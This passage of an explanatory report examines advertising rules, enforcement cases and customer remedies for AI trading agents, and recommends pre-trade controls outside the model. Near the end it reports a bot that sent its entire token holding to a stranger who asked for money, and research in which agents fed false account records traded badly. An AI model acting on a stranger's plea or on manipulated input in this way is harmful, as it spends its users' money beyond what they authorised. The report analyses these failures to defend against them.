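- It has policies designed to ensure that the results are relevant to the finances and aims of the intended audience.
- It gives enough information for that audience to understand the criteria and assumptions behind the results.
- It gives enough information to understand the risks and limits of relying on them.

The first condition is the hardest for a retail seller to meet. When the SEC adopted the rule in 2020, the agency said that advisers generally could not show hypothetical performance to a mass audience, because they would not know enough about the people seeing it. A backtest on a public website or in a social media ad is therefore very hard to justify.

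An exception covers interactive tools that customers use to simulate possible outcomes. The adviser must explain the tool's method and limits, and disclose that its results are hypothetical and may vary with each use. An agent that lets customers test a strategy might qualify, but an ad showing the best result someone got from it would not.

The net-return requirement matters a lot for small accounts. Suppose the invented ad's 412% gain came from a two-year simulation that included exchange fees but not the subscription, which would cost $1,176 over that period. A $1,000 account would have gained $4,120 before the subscription and $2,944, or about 294%, after it. A $200 account would have gained $824 before the subscription but lost $352 after it. An honest ad would therefore have to give the account size as well as the return.

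Brokers follow a separate FINRA rule, which requires fair and balanced communications and has traditionally kept backtests out of retail advertising. A reviewer should find out whether a broker or an adviser issued the ad before deciding which standard applies.

### How the UK controls promotions

In the UK, the first check is whether the seller may advertise at all. A financial promotion is an invitation or inducement to invest. A business may communicate one only if it is authorised, an authorised firm has approved the content, or an exemption applies. Breaking this rule is a crime, even for a seller abroad if the promotion can have an effect in the UK.

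The FCA then requires authorised firms to make their promotions "fair, clear and not misleading". For shares and similar investments, past performance must not be the most prominent feature of an ad. The firm generally has to show at least five years of results, or the whole record if shorter, and explain the effect of fees on any gross return. Simulated past performance must be based on the actual record of the same or underlying investments and carry a prominent warning. The invented ad consists almost entirely of performance figures, so it would fail even if they were accurate.

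Since October 2023, additional rules have applied to crypto promotions, including those for signals and portfolio management. Unless an exemption applies, an authorised firm must make or approve the promotion, or a crypto firm registered with the FCA under anti-money-laundering rules must make it. Promotions must carry a risk warning advising customers not to invest unless they are prepared to lose all their money, and not to expect protection if something goes wrong.

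After a new customer asks to see an offer they can act on, the firm must also impose a cooling-off period of at least 24 hours before letting them proceed. It can use that time for the appropriateness test. The FCA bans incentives such as sign-up bonuses and refer-a-friend rewards. A free month with a crypto bot could count as a banned incentive if its purpose is to get the customer trading.

### The general ban on deceptive claims

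The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive advertising by almost any business, whatever the agent trades. An ad is deceptive if a claim or omission is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that would affect their decision. The seller also needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim, such as an 87% win rate, before publishing it.

Under the FTC's guidance on endorsements, a customer's success story implies that other customers can expect similar results. If most do worse, the seller should clearly disclose what customers generally achieve. "Results not typical" in small print is unlikely to be enough. Influencers must disclose payments, free subscriptions and other connections that could affect how people judge their praise. The seller can be liable for claims it pays them to make.

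Calling a product "AI" is also a factual claim. If the product follows a fixed rule in ordinary code, the claim can be deceptive even when every performance figure is correct.

### Who falls outside each rule

| Rule | Unlicensed software seller | Influencer |
|---|---|---|
| CFTC Rule 4.41 | Covered if it gives paid advice on futures or event contracts, even if exempt from registration | Appears to be covered when showing an advisor's simulated results |
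| NFA Rule 2-29 | Outside unless it is a member | Outside, but a member that commissions the post may have to answer for it |
| SEC Marketing Rule | Outside if it is a genuine publisher or properly registered only with a state | Usually outside, but an SEC-registered adviser must oversee endorsements it pays for |
| UK promotion rules | Covered when it promotes an investment or investment service | Covered when acting in the course of business |
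| FTC's ban on deception | Covered | Covered when endorsing a product |

Sellers not covered by the specific rules may still be breaking broader laws against fraud. To prove fraud, an official has to show that the seller deceived someone, and often that it did so knowingly or recklessly, whereas under Rule 4.41 a missing warning is itself a violation.

No federal rule prescribes a standard warning to accompany a backtest in an ad for a bot that trades crypto without leverage. The FTC could challenge a misleading figure, but only after the ad had appeared.

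### The CFTC's proposal of December 2026

CFTC release 9333-26 of December 3, 2026, which proposes giving direct exchange members a broker, also covers marketing and incentive programmes. CoinLab reports that the marketing rules would apply to exchanges and clearing houses, and that the standards for incentive programmes would also apply to swap execution facilities, another type of trading venue. A year earlier, CFTC staff had listed bans on abusive sales and marketing among the broker duties that are missing when customers join a clearing house directly.

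Gayed (2026) reports in *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* that the CFTC's 226-page document restricts undisclosed influencer promotions, "risk-free" bonuses, bookmaker-style odds displays, and funding by credit card. These practices could all affect customers who use an agent. For example, a "risk-free" bonus might persuade someone to connect an untested agent because the first losses seem to cost nothing.

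According to Cryptured, the part on direct clearing would also stop a clearing house from lending to its direct members or using one member's property to cover another's losses. An agent that now sends orders straight to an exchange would have to go through the customer's designated broker, which could notice if the agent started trading wildly.

The proposal would not bind third-party bot sellers directly, because they are neither exchanges nor clearing houses, but it could still affect their ads. *CFTC Proposes Marketing and Incentive Rules for Exchanges* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that exchanges would be liable for third-party marketing. An exchange that pays a bot seller for each referred customer would therefore have a strong reason to read the seller's ads and stop paying for misleading ones.

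A seller that has no arrangement with the exchange and earns only its $49 subscription is much less likely to be affected, as is an AI company whose general assistant can place trades. Consumer groups commenting on the proposal could ask the CFTC to state whether a referral commission, a rebate or permission to use the exchange's API is enough to make the exchange responsible for the seller's claims.

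An exchange cannot monitor everyone who mentions its contracts, and if it were liable for every such ad, it might cut off small developers who have done nothing wrong. Making exchanges liable only for ads by sellers they pay or promote would avoid most of that problem, but it would leave only the FTC and the CFTC's existing rules to police independent sellers.

An earlier CFTC proposal, from July, may apply more directly to the agents. It would require an exchange whose affiliate trades on that exchange to show customers a notice before they enter any orders in a session. According to Willkie, a law firm, the exchange would also have to make brokers and "any other operator of an electronic order-entry interface" deliver the notice. A bot seller with its own app could be such an operator. The customer would have to acknowledge the notice, so the CFTC would need to decide whether an agent can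 do so on the customer's behalf. If it can, the customer may never see the notice.

Some limits on incentives already exist. Finance Magnates' *CFTC Puts Prediction-Market Rewards Under the Microscope* describes Letter 26-23, in which CFTC staff explained how current law applies to exchanges' reward programmes. Staff wanted safeguards to stop an affiliate from changing a published programme's terms before the benefit reaches the customer. They also considered short, fixed and transparent terms more likely to satisfy competition requirements.

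The 60-day comment period for the December proposal starts when the Federal Register publishes it, not when it is announced. Tupikova gives December 8 as the publication date. If that is the Federal Register date, the period ends in early February 2027. The CFTC proposed its rule on which event contracts to allow in June and issued the final version about six months later, on December 4, so a final marketing rule before summer 2027 would be quick.

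### Marking up the advertisement

The invented ad does not mention what the agent trades, so a reader can't tell which rules apply. The next table lists the ad's faults under each rule, assuming the rule covers the seller and customers have used the agent for six months.

| Rule | "Wins 87% of trades" | "Up 412% in backtests" | "From $49 a month" |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFTC Rule 4.41 | Misleading if the trades were simulated or the losses were large | No warning next to the figure | Misleading if it hides other significant charges |
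| NFA Rule 2-29 | No sign that it represents all comparable accounts, and no mention of losses | Not allowed after three months of real results | Omits exchange fees |
| SEC Marketing Rule | No dates or discussion of risk; the seller must be able to prove it | Aimed at a mass audience, with no net return or assumptions | Not deducted from the 412% |
| UK promotion rules | Past performance dominates the ad | No dates or warning about simulated results | No approval by an authorised firm and, for crypto, no risk warning |
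| FTC's ban on deception | Needs evidence before publication; implies that customers make money | Implies that customers can expect a similar return | Misleading if customers must pay more to use the agent |

The win rate could be accurate and still mislead, since an agent that pays an average of 90 cents a contract and wins 87% of the time loses money. Adding the disclaimer "past performance does not guarantee future results" would not fix this, because the agent had already lost money.

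The simplest lawful version for American customers leaves out performance altogether:

> This AI agent trades event contracts in your own exchange account. It costs $49 a month, plus exchange fees. You could lose all the money you put in.

The seller must be able to show that the agent really uses AI and that there are no other charges. The seller must also hold any required registration, because good wording does not make up for operating without one.

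A seller that wants to advertise results should use those of real customers. With invented figures, the ad might read:

> Past performance is not necessarily indicative of future results. From January to June 2026, 400 customer accounts used this agent, including 150 that have since closed. After exchange fees and the $49 monthly subscription, the median account lost 8%, and 116 accounts made money. You could lose all the money you put in.

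If the agent has no live customers yet, an exempt signal seller could still show a backtest of event contracts. The seller would have to give the dates, the account size and the return after all costs, state that no customer earned that return, and put the CFTC's full warning beside the backtest. An SEC-registered adviser should leave a backtest of stock trades out of a public ad.

None of these versions would be lawful for UK retail customers as written, because the UK either bans selling event contracts to them or generally treats the contracts as bets, which have separate advertising rules. A crypto version would need an authorised or registered firm behind it, the standard risk warning and the 24-hour wait.

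### What the disclosures still leave out

A seller whose agent lost money for most customers would choose the first rewritten ad. The advertising rules would allow this because they mostly control how a seller presents its results and do not require it to publish any.

Registered commodity trading advisors that direct customers' accounts generally have to disclose more. CFTC Rule 4.35, available on eCFR, requires them to give prospective clients up to five years of results for the trading programme, including its worst fall from a peak. They must also state how many accounts the programme has, how many customers opened and closed an account at a gain, and how many did so at a loss. An advisor that has never directed an account must disclose this prominently.

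The rule also forbids an advisor from combining accounts whose returns differ materially. If one customer with $1 million gains 10% while 99 customers with $1,000 each lose 30%, the combined return is 6.4%, even though 99% of the customers lost money. An exempt seller, or a broker that calls its agent accounts self-directed, does not have to follow this rule or provide the rest of the document.

Even a document that complies with Rule 4.35 could omit facts that matter for an agent run by a language model:

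| Missing disclosure | Why the customer needs it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, and the date it came into use | The advertised record may belong to a model that the seller no longer uses |
| Changes to instructions, data or tools since testing | A small change can produce a different strategy under the same name |
| Number of live accounts, including closed ones, for each version | Most of the record may come from an earlier version, or from a handful of users |
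| Median customer result after all costs | An average can be positive when most customers lose, and a trading return may leave out the subscription and the AI company's charges |

Under Rule 4.35, advisors report results by "trading program", but the rule does not define when a new model makes a new programme. An advisor must correct a disclosure document that becomes materially inaccurate, usually within 21 days for existing clients. Replacing the model that chooses every trade would seem to require a correction, but a seller could argue that the programme's aims and markets had not changed. The CFTC could settle this with a short guidance note, without a new rule.

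A median would be useful even if sellers object that each customer gives the agent different instructions. It would show how customers as a group have done, which is what a new customer most needs to know before adding their own instructions. A broker could also publish separate figures for agents that trade stocks, options and crypto.

The FCA already requires something similar for contracts for difference, which let customers bet on price changes without owning the asset. Since 2019, firms selling these contracts to retail customers have had to publish the percentage of retail accounts that lost money over the previous 12 months. The figure includes trading costs, and firms must update it every three months. Brokers with linked agents could calculate a similar figure from their own records, as long as they stated that it leaves out what customers pay the AI company.

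## What enforcement has punished and what customers recovered

American regulators have brought cases over trading bots and claims about AI, mostly against sellers who took customers' money or lied about the technology. None of the cases below concerns an agent run by a language model that placed real trades for its users. Some ended in settlements in which the firm neither admitted nor denied the findings, and others are complaints, which contain only allegations.

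### Bots that traded little or did not exist

Mirror Trading International (MTI), a South African company, credited its success to an algorithm that used AI and machine learning to trade for its users, according to Finance Magnates. It recruited through multi-level marketing, in which customers earn money by recruiting others. In *Statement of Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson Regarding CFTC Consent Order*, Johnson (2023) says that the company and its chief executive, Cornelius Steynberg, took nearly 30,000 bitcoin from at least 23,000 people in the United States. BehindMLM's *CFTC secures $3.4 bill def. judgment against MTI’s Steynberg* quotes the court's finding that Steynberg traded only a small portion of the bitcoin, and unprofitably.

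Steynberg did not defend the case. In April 2023 a federal court in Texas ordered him to pay $1.73 billion in restitution and a penalty of the same size, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court Orders South African CEO to Pay Over $3.4 Billion* (2023). The CFTC's *Federal Court Orders South African Company to Pay Over $1.7 Billion* (2023) describes a second order, issued against the company that September. Both orders set the same restitution figure, so they appear to cover the same losses, and the two amounts should not be added together.

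The CFTC used a case that matches MTI's in a January 2024 customer advisory, "AI Won't Turn Trading Bots into Money Machines". Orrick's *Securities regulators issue guidance and an RFC on AI trading scams* (2024) explains that the advisory was about platforms that claim AI can guarantee huge returns. FINRA issued its own warning the same day, telling investors to check that a seller is registered and to be wary of extravagant claims even from registered firms. In a second advisory, from March 2025, the CFTC (2025) warned that fraudsters now use generative AI to make fake identity documents, trading websites and live video chats. A video call with a bot's supposed founder is therefore poor evidence that the founder exists.

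Fraudsters can also use the promise of AI to attract investors. The SEC (2025) alleges that four investment clubs, including AI Wealth, advertised on social media and then sent members supposedly AI-generated tips on WhatsApp. After winning members' trust, the clubs steered them to three crypto platforms, including Morocoin, that claimed to hold government licences. According to the complaint, the platforms were fake and no trading took place on them. Members who tried to withdraw had to pay fees in advance, and the group took at least $14 million. A careful member could have checked the tips for weeks and found them good without learning whether the platform was real.

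In May 2026 the SEC (2026) sued Nathan Fuller, a Texan who had raised about $12.3 million from some 150 investors. He allegedly told them that AI bots would profit from price gaps between crypto platforms. He allegedly told some that they were guaranteed to more than double their money in as little as 21 days, and that federal deposit insurance covered it. The SEC says the bots did not work as he described. It alleges that he spent at least $6.2 million on himself and paid earlier investors about $5.5 million from newer investors' money, as in a Ponzi scheme, which together account for about 95% of what he raised.

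5 Fruits Enterprises took $4.7 million from more than 140 people for automated options trading but allegedly had no bots, according to Bloomberg Government's *Vegas Firm’s Options Trading Bots Didn’t Really Exist, SEC Says* (2025).

Customers could have rejected some of these offers by calculating what the promised returns implied. Bloomberg Government's *Crypto Investment Firm, Founder Hit With CFTC Fraud Charges* (2025) describes Wolf Capital, which promised up to 3.5% a day and collected over $10 million from more than 3,000 people. At 3.5% a day, with profits reinvested, $100 would grow to about $28 million in a year.

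### Real trading with invented results

A seller can also trade honestly, lose money, and then lie about the losses. In July 2026 the CFTC sued Trevor Vernon and his company, Argent Capital Management, which traded stock-index futures, options and crypto for a fund. Orrick's *CFTC charges commodity pool operator with $14M fraud and ‘Ponzi-like’ scheme* (2026) reports that the fund took in over $14 million from at least 60 people and allegedly showed them steady profits while its trading lost more than $8.6 million. The Block's *CFTC charges North Carolina man over alleged $14 million crypto, futures fraud* (2026) reports that the false results went out in monthly emails and quarterly updates.

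The reports do not describe Argent as selling a bot, but any bot seller that holds customers' money could do the same thing. This would be much harder if the money were in the customer's own exchange account, because the customer could compare the seller's emails with the balance shown by the exchange.

### Overstated AI

"AI washing" means claiming that a product uses AI when it doesn't, or exaggerating what its AI does. The SEC (2024) settled its first two AI-washing cases in March 2024, penalising two investment advisers. Delphia had told customers that it used their data to make its AI smarter, so that it could predict which companies were "about to make it big". The SEC found that Delphia did not have the AI capabilities it claimed. Global Predictions had falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and misrepresented its forecasts as expert and AI-driven.

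Rimar Capital claimed to use AI to trade automatically in customers' accounts, so the service it described is closer to the products now on sale. In October 2024 the SEC (2024) found that Rimar had falsely described its platform as AI-driven and misrepresented its returns and the amount of money it managed. The owner, Itai Liptz, raised nearly $4 million from 45 investors to develop the business and used some of the money for personal expenses.

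These cases may be less useful as precedents now that anyone can add a language model to a product in an afternoon. A seller whose bot queries a language model before each trade can truthfully say that the bot uses AI. An official would instead have to show that the seller lied about what the AI achieves, which requires examining trading records as well as the software.

### A 2,700% return from three weeks of results

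Titan Global, an adviser that sold complex strategies through a phone app, advertised "annualized" returns of up to 2,700% for its crypto strategy. The SEC (2023) found that the figure assumed the strategy's first three weeks would repeat for a whole year, and that Titan did not disclose this in the ads. If Titan compounded the returns, a three-week gain of about 21% would produce that figure, because repeating it about 17 times multiplies the starting amount by roughly 28. A crypto strategy can easily gain that much in three weeks when coin prices are rising, regardless of the manager's skill.

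This was the first case under the SEC's amended Marketing Rule. Titan broke the rule by leaving out the assumption and by showing hypothetical performance without the policies the rule requires. The second violation matters for reviewers because the SEC can prove it without showing that anyone was deceived.

Titan's contracts also contained a liability disclaimer that gave customers the false impression they had given up claims the law does not let them give up. Global Predictions had an unlawful disclaimer too. A customer of a registered adviser should therefore not drop a complaint just because the contract seems to rule it out.

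### Sellers without a licence

American regulators often add registration charges to a fraud case, as the CFTC did with MTI. States can move faster by ordering a seller to stop before any trial. In April 2023, California's financial regulator issued such orders against five sellers of supposed AI crypto trading. One of them, Maxpread Technologies, had presented a computer-generated avatar as its chief executive. These orders can protect future customers but do not by themselves return any money.

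In the UK, promoting an investment without permission can be an offence even when every claim is true. In October 2025, the FCA sued HTX, a crypto exchange formerly called Huobi, in the High Court, accusing it of unlawfully promoting crypto services to UK customers on its website and social media. The claim is partly against "persons unknown" because it is unclear who owns and runs the exchange. A court order against such a business may be hard to enforce, and its customers would also struggle to find someone to hold responsible.

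The FCA has also prosecuted influencers. In May 2024 it charged nine people, several of them known from reality television, over Instagram posts about an unauthorised currency-trading scheme. A joint operation with foreign regulators in June 2025 led to three arrests in the UK and more than 650 requests to take down social media posts. The maximum sentence for an unlawful promotion is two years in prison.

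More often, the FCA only adds the seller to its public Warning List. In the first year of its crypto promotion rules, it issued about 1,700 alerts and had more than 900 scam websites taken down. The list takes a minute to check, but a seller's absence from it is weak evidence that the seller is legitimate, because a new fake bot may operate for weeks before anyone reports it.

### How much money came back

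| Case | Legal basis | Sanction or stage reached | Money returned to customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTI | Currency and fund fraud; no registration | $1.73 billion restitution; equal penalty for the chief executive | Liquidators sold 1,281 bitcoin; the CFTC's own collection was on hold |
| Morocoin | Securities fraud | SEC complaint, December 2025 | None reported |
| Fuller | Securities fraud; unregistered securities | SEC complaint, May 2026 | None reported |
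| Argent | Fraud by an unregistered fund operator | CFTC complaint, July 2026 | None reported |
| Delphia | Advisers Act and Marketing Rule | $225,000 penalty | None announced |
| Global Predictions | Advisers Act and Marketing Rule | $175,000 penalty | None announced |
| Rimar | Securities fraud; fraud by an adviser | $310,000 in penalties; bar on the owner | Up to $310,000, under a plan approved in April 2026 |
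| Titan | Advisers Act and Marketing Rule | $1,050,052 in penalty, repayment and interest | $1,026,544 |

The MTI orders made headlines, but the company was already in liquidation. BehindMLM's *CFTC secures $1.7 billion Mirror Trading International judgment* quotes a term that stopped the CFTC from collecting while American bankruptcy proceedings continued. The South African liquidators made most of the known recoveries. Ryan (2021), in *R4-billion in bitcoin traced as MTI placed into final liquidation*, reported that they had recovered 1,281 bitcoin from a broker in Belize and sold them for about R1.1 billion, or roughly $75 million. Those coins were about 4% of the bitcoin in the court order.

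The liquidators had traced about 8,000 more coins on the blockchain, but this did not give them the power to move the coins. The liquidators were still pursuing claims in England in May 2026, when a judge refused to throw the case out, according to South Square's *New Judgment* (2026).

Titan's customers did far better. The SEC's *Order Authorizing the Transfer to the U.S. Department of the Treasury* (2025) records payments to 19,164 people, covering 99.99% of their losses as calculated under the settlement. The average payment was about $54 and the largest was $4,596.64. Titan was still in business, knew who its customers were and had to run the repayment at its own expense. Even so, the SEC did not close the fund until almost two years after the settlement.

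Rimar's investors will get much less. According to the SEC's *Order Approving Plan of Distribution* (2026), the fund consists of the $310,000 in penalties plus any interest, which is about 8% of what the investors put in. The owner's repayment of $213,611 added no money to the fund, because the SEC counted it as settled by money he had earlier advanced to the companies. The fund goes to people who bought a stake in the business, so customers whose accounts Rimar traded get nothing from it unless they also invested in the company.

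Delphia's penalty was only $225,000 for false claims made over about four years. A larger seller could treat a sum like that as an advertising expense, although a public finding of fraud or deception can drive away customers and business partners.

### Fewer cases since 2025

NPR's *As crypto and prediction markets expand, their regulator shrinks* (2026) found that the CFTC brought nearly 80% fewer enforcement actions in 2025 than its annual average for the previous decade. It ended the year with 21% fewer staff than its average over the same period.

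Other counts also show a decline. The Senate Banking Committee (2026) cites Reuters figures of 58 actions in the 2024 fiscal year and 11 in the 12 months after the change of administration. Money ordered fell from over $17.1 billion to less than $1 billion, but this overstates the decline because the collapsed exchange FTX accounted for $12.7 billion of the 2024 total. *Reed Presses CFTC Chair on Lack of Enforcement Action*, from the Office of Senator Jack Reed, gives a much lower count based on the CFTC's website, with one new action in 2025 and one in 2026 at the time of his letter. It also reports that the enforcement division shrank from 140 people to 105.

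Former CFTC lawyers told NPR that the decline was deliberate. One of them, Joe Konizeski, said that Caroline Pham, then acting chairman, had announced the agency was closing all its crypto cases, and that staff dropped matters only marginally linked to crypto. Konizeski had inside knowledge but also a grievance, because he was forced out in 2025. Pham did not respond to NPR's request for comment.

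The agency told NPR that it is on track to hire roughly 100 people in "mission critical areas" by the end of 2026, but did not say how many would work in enforcement. In its April budget request, it had sought only three more enforcement staff, according to Coin Insider's *AI Helps CFTC Manage Crypto, Prediction Market Growth*. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, planned to start reviewing the staff cuts in December.

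The CFTC still brings some enforcement cases. Besides the Argent case, it filed a complaint in August against Goliath Ventures and its chief executive over money they took for crypto trading (Bulusu, 2026, *CFTC commits to clear digital asset rules amid Florida fraud action*). It has also been watching traders in event contracts. Foley & Lardner's *CFTC Enforcement Brings Another Event Contracts Case* (2026) describes a July settlement with a former congressman who had traded a contract on an event he controlled. He agreed to give up about $17,500 in profit, pay a penalty of the same size and stop trading for three years.

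A February 2026 advisory on event contracts listed similar priorities: insider trading, wash trades, spoofing, fraud and manipulation. The law firm Baker McKenzie expects the CFTC to leave most small retail matters to the exchanges and follow up on what they report. A customer who suspects misconduct in an event-contract market should therefore report it to the exchange as well as the CFTC.

Critics describe a similar retreat at the SEC. In *Demolition by Design*, Stark (2026) told senators that the agency had dismantled its specialised crypto enforcement unit and dropped cases it was winning. Stark ran the SEC's internet enforcement office for 11 years and is now one of the harshest critics of its crypto policy. The SEC still pursues alleged theft from retail investors, as in the Morocoin and Fuller cases, so any retreat matters more for exchanges, token issuers and practices that fall short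 of theft.

### Why fraud law rarely reaches an honest agent that loses money

Fraud law works best when a seller has stated a fact that officials can check. Bank records show whether money went to an exchange or to a car dealer, and inspecting the software shows whether the bot exists. Officials don't always have to prove a deliberate lie. Clifford Boro, a Rimar board member, was charged under two parts of the Securities Act that require only negligence.

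Suppose a seller describes its agent accurately, states every fee and warns that customers could lose everything. The agent then loses 30% of their money in three months. There is no fraud, because nobody lied or stole. The loss is also weak evidence of any other wrongdoing, since most agents in independent live tests lost money too.

This limit is reasonable up to a point. If customers could reclaim every trading loss, they would keep the gains and leave the seller with the losses, and no honest firm could afford to offer an agent. But a seller can honestly describe a product that almost nobody should buy, such as a $69-a-month bot for a $250 account.

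American regulators have come closest to acting against AI trading agents in cases about earnings claims. In 2023 the FTC settled with WealthPress, which sold trade recommendations by telling customers they came from an expert's successful system. Many customers lost money on the trades. The company agreed to pay $1.2 million in refunds and a $500,000 penalty. WealthPress did send the recommendations, so the case shows that a seller can be penalised even when it delivers its product. But the FTC's case depended on deceptive claims, and a seller that promised nothing would have been much harder to pursue.

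Rules on the product itself would protect customers more. Regulation Best Interest's limit on excessive trading and the UK's Consumer Duty can both apply even when a firm hasn't lied, though each covers only certain firms.

Regulators that rely on complaints are also less likely to hear about a legitimate agent that loses money than about a fake one. The victim of a fake bot finds out when a withdrawal fails, and has an obvious reason to complain. A customer whose legitimate agent loses 5% a month can withdraw what is left at any time, and may blame the market or their own instructions.

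### What to do after a loss

The customer should first cut off the agent at the account that holds the money, by deleting the API key or disconnecting the agent at the broker, and then cancel any pending orders. If someone else may have a copy of a crypto wallet's private key, the customer should move the coins to a new wallet. Changing the old wallet's password does not help, because the private key still works.

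Next comes the evidence, which the customer should save before cancelling any subscription, since cancelling may remove access to it:

- The broker's or exchange's trade history, and the agent's own log of what it tried to do.
- The instructions, chats and approval prompts, with their dates.
- The seller's ads, performance claims and terms, as they were when the customer signed up.
- Bills, bank records and, for crypto, wallet addresses and transaction numbers.

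Victims of a fake bot should call their bank or card company the same day, because a payment is easiest to stop before the money moves on. UK banks must generally reimburse people tricked into sending a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000. The rule does not cover a transfer to the customer's own account at a crypto exchange, even if the customer then sends the coins to a fraudster, which is how many fake bots collect money.

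If the firm is real, the customer should send a written complaint through its official channel and ask for a specific sum. "I set a limit of $100 per order and your log shows an order for $1,000" is a much stronger complaint than "The agent lost money." If the firm refuses, the next step depends on who caused the loss.

| Who caused the loss | Next step | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| US stockbroker | FINRA arbitration | The customer must file within six years and show that the broker did something wrong |
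| Broker or adviser registered with the CFTC | CFTC reparations or National Futures Association arbitration | Generally two years to file |
| Unregistered US seller | The process in the contract or a court claim, plus reports to the FTC and the state regulator | The seller may have no money, or be abroad |
| AI company | The process in its terms | A low cap on liability |
| FCA-authorised firm | Financial Ombudsman Service | Covers regulated services, which so far exclude most crypto trading |
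| Unauthorised UK seller | Reports to the police and the FCA | Usually no ombudsman or compensation scheme |

In arbitration, a private arbitrator decides the dispute instead of a court, and the decision is normally final. FINRA arbitrators usually decide claims of up to $50,000 from documents alone, so the saved logs may be the customer's only evidence. A broker's app may use a different forum for disputes over crypto or event contracts, and each product's customer agreement specifies the forum.

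The CFTC's reparations programme lets customers seek compensation from a registered firm without hiring a lawyer. Filing costs between $50 and $250, depending on the procedure. The customer must show that the firm broke the Commodity Exchange Act or a CFTC rule and that this caused the loss. Customers cannot use the programme against a signal seller that is exempt and unregistered. It may not help people who trade directly on an exchange, because it is designed for disputes with brokers and advisers.

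In the UK, a firm generally has eight weeks to answer a complaint. The customer can then take it to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free, usually within six months of the firm's final answer. The ombudsman decides what is fair and reasonable, and the firm must comply if the customer accepts the decision. Customers of an agent sold without fraud have a better chance here than under fraud law, because they can argue that the firm should never have let them use the product. Compensation schemes in both countries can help when a firm that held customers' assets fails, but they do not cover ordinary trading losses.

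Anyone who has lost money to a fake bot should also expect a second fraud. Criminals trade lists of victims, then pose as lawyers, blockchain investigators or officials who have found the missing money and need a fee or "tax" to release it. Genuine regulators do not charge victims to return their money. The CFTC warned in its 2025 advisory that fraudsters use AI to forge government documents, so an official-looking letter is not proof that a case is real. Victims can check by looking up the agency's phone number independently and calling to ask whether the case exists.

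## Limits and controls to build into the agent and the account

Fraud law rarely helps a customer whose agent loses money without any deception, so the best protection is to limit what the agent can lose. Some limits belong in the agent and others in the account it trades from.

### The $250,000 mistake

On February 20, 2026, an OpenAI employee named Nik Pash gave a bot called Lobstar Wilde a crypto wallet containing $50,000. The bot's goal was to turn that into $1 million, according to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*. Two days later, a stranger on X asked the bot for 4 SOL, about $300 in cryptocurrency, for his uncle's medical treatment. The bot sent him 52.4 million tokens of a memecoin called LOBSTAR, its entire holding.

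The bot's own post, which ForkLog quotes, put the loss at a quarter of a million dollars, while the OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) puts it at $441,000. Both figures are paper values. The recipient sold some of the tokens for about $40,000, according to Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026).

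DEXTools' *AI Agent Lobstar Wilde Accidentally Transfers $250K in Tokens* reports that Pash blamed a session reset, saying it made the bot lose its record of the wallet and mistake the whole holding for newly bought tokens. Outside observers suspected a misplaced decimal point or an interface error. Whatever the cause, a few lines of ordinary code could have blocked any transfer above $500. Pash had instead told the bot to "make no mistakes", according to Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026).

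A customer can rule out this loss by using an agent that cannot withdraw money. But an agent that can only trade can still lose everything through bad trades, so it needs trading limits too.

### What existing law leaves open

Brokers and professional trading firms already have to control automated orders. Under the SEC's market access rule, brokers that send orders to stock exchanges must block any order that exceeds preset credit limits, has an implausible price or size, or looks like a duplicate. UK rules inherited from the EU require firms that trade by algorithm to test their software, limit repeated trades and be able to cancel all their open orders at once.

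These rules mainly protect markets and firms. A broker can set its size limit far above what one customer can afford to lose, and a retail user who runs an agent does not count as a trading firm.

| Failure | Control | Where it sits | What it adds to existing law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread instruction | A plain statement of the order for the user to confirm, and a maximum order size | Agent and broker | A limit based on the customer's own budget |
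| Invented or stale fact | Ordinary code that checks the price, balance and positions before each order | Between the model and the broker | A check on the facts behind an order as well as its size |
| Manipulated input | A list of permitted markets, a cap on each event and no power to withdraw | Broker or exchange | A limit on the damage; bans on manipulation punish the culprit afterwards |
| Repeated orders | A unique number for each intended trade, and a maximum number of orders per hour | Broker or exchange | Duplicate checks for crypto and event contracts, which the SEC's rule does not cover |
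| Changed model | Notice, a retest and a return to approving each trade | Seller | Notice for customers of exempt sellers and self-directed accounts |
| Many agents making the same trade | Automatic halts, and a limit on customers' combined orders | Seller and broker | A response before the price moves far enough for an exchange to pause trading |

### Why the checks must run outside the model

A seller can write "never risk more than $100" into an agent's instructions, and a good model will usually follow them. But the model can lose track of the limit, apply it to the wrong positions or follow later text that contradicts it. A pre-trade check in ordinary code compares the amount at risk with the limit and rejects any order that exceeds it, regardless of what the model has written.

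*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when an agent has the wrong information about its own account. Each agent started with $5,000 in a simulated account and traded about 100 large Nasdaq stocks over one month of past prices, with no trading fees. One type of agent chose its own tools and steps, while the other followed a fixed sequence.

The researchers gave the fixed-sequence agent a false record showing that it always held a certain stock. It kept selling that stock, and because the simulation allowed short selling (selling borrowed shares), its short position grew while the market rose. The account fell to $1,929, a loss of 61%. With correct records, the same agent gained 0.9%.

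The more flexible agent got the opposite false record, showing that it never held the stock, so it kept buying. It gained 9.8%, against 7.8% with correct records, because it put more money into a rising market. A customer who looked only at the balance would have thought the agent was working well.

A check outside the model helps only if it uses the broker's own records. In these tests the actual trading record stayed correct, so a position limit based on it could have stopped both agents early. A limit based on the agent's memory would have repeated the agent's mistake. The tests involved deliberate interference over a single month, so they show how bad such errors can get but don't measure how common they are.

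Published designs rarely include such checks. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) examined the released code of seven academic trading systems and found that none enforced a stop-loss or position limit outside the model. None of the seven could place real orders, so a missing limit matters less there than in a product on sale. But Wang and Saxena say that builders copy these designs, so a buyer should ask a small seller what limits it added.

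### False facts and repeated orders

An agent may read an hour-old article that lists a contract at 40 cents when it now trades at 55. The simplest protection is a limit order, which sets the most the agent will pay. With a limit of 42 cents, the agent would not buy at 55.

The agent can look for a second source before it trades on news. *TrustTrade* (2026) describes a system that compares reports from several agents, scores their credibility and adds market signals computed by ordinary code. This made the agents' decisions more consistent, but the test covered only the first quarter of 2024, and the system still relied on reports written by a language model.

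Agreement among sources or models can also be misleading. Several websites may repeat one original story, as crypto sites did with Polystrat's figures. Similar models make similar mistakes, and Wang and Saxena cite a study in which ten forecasting models were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones.

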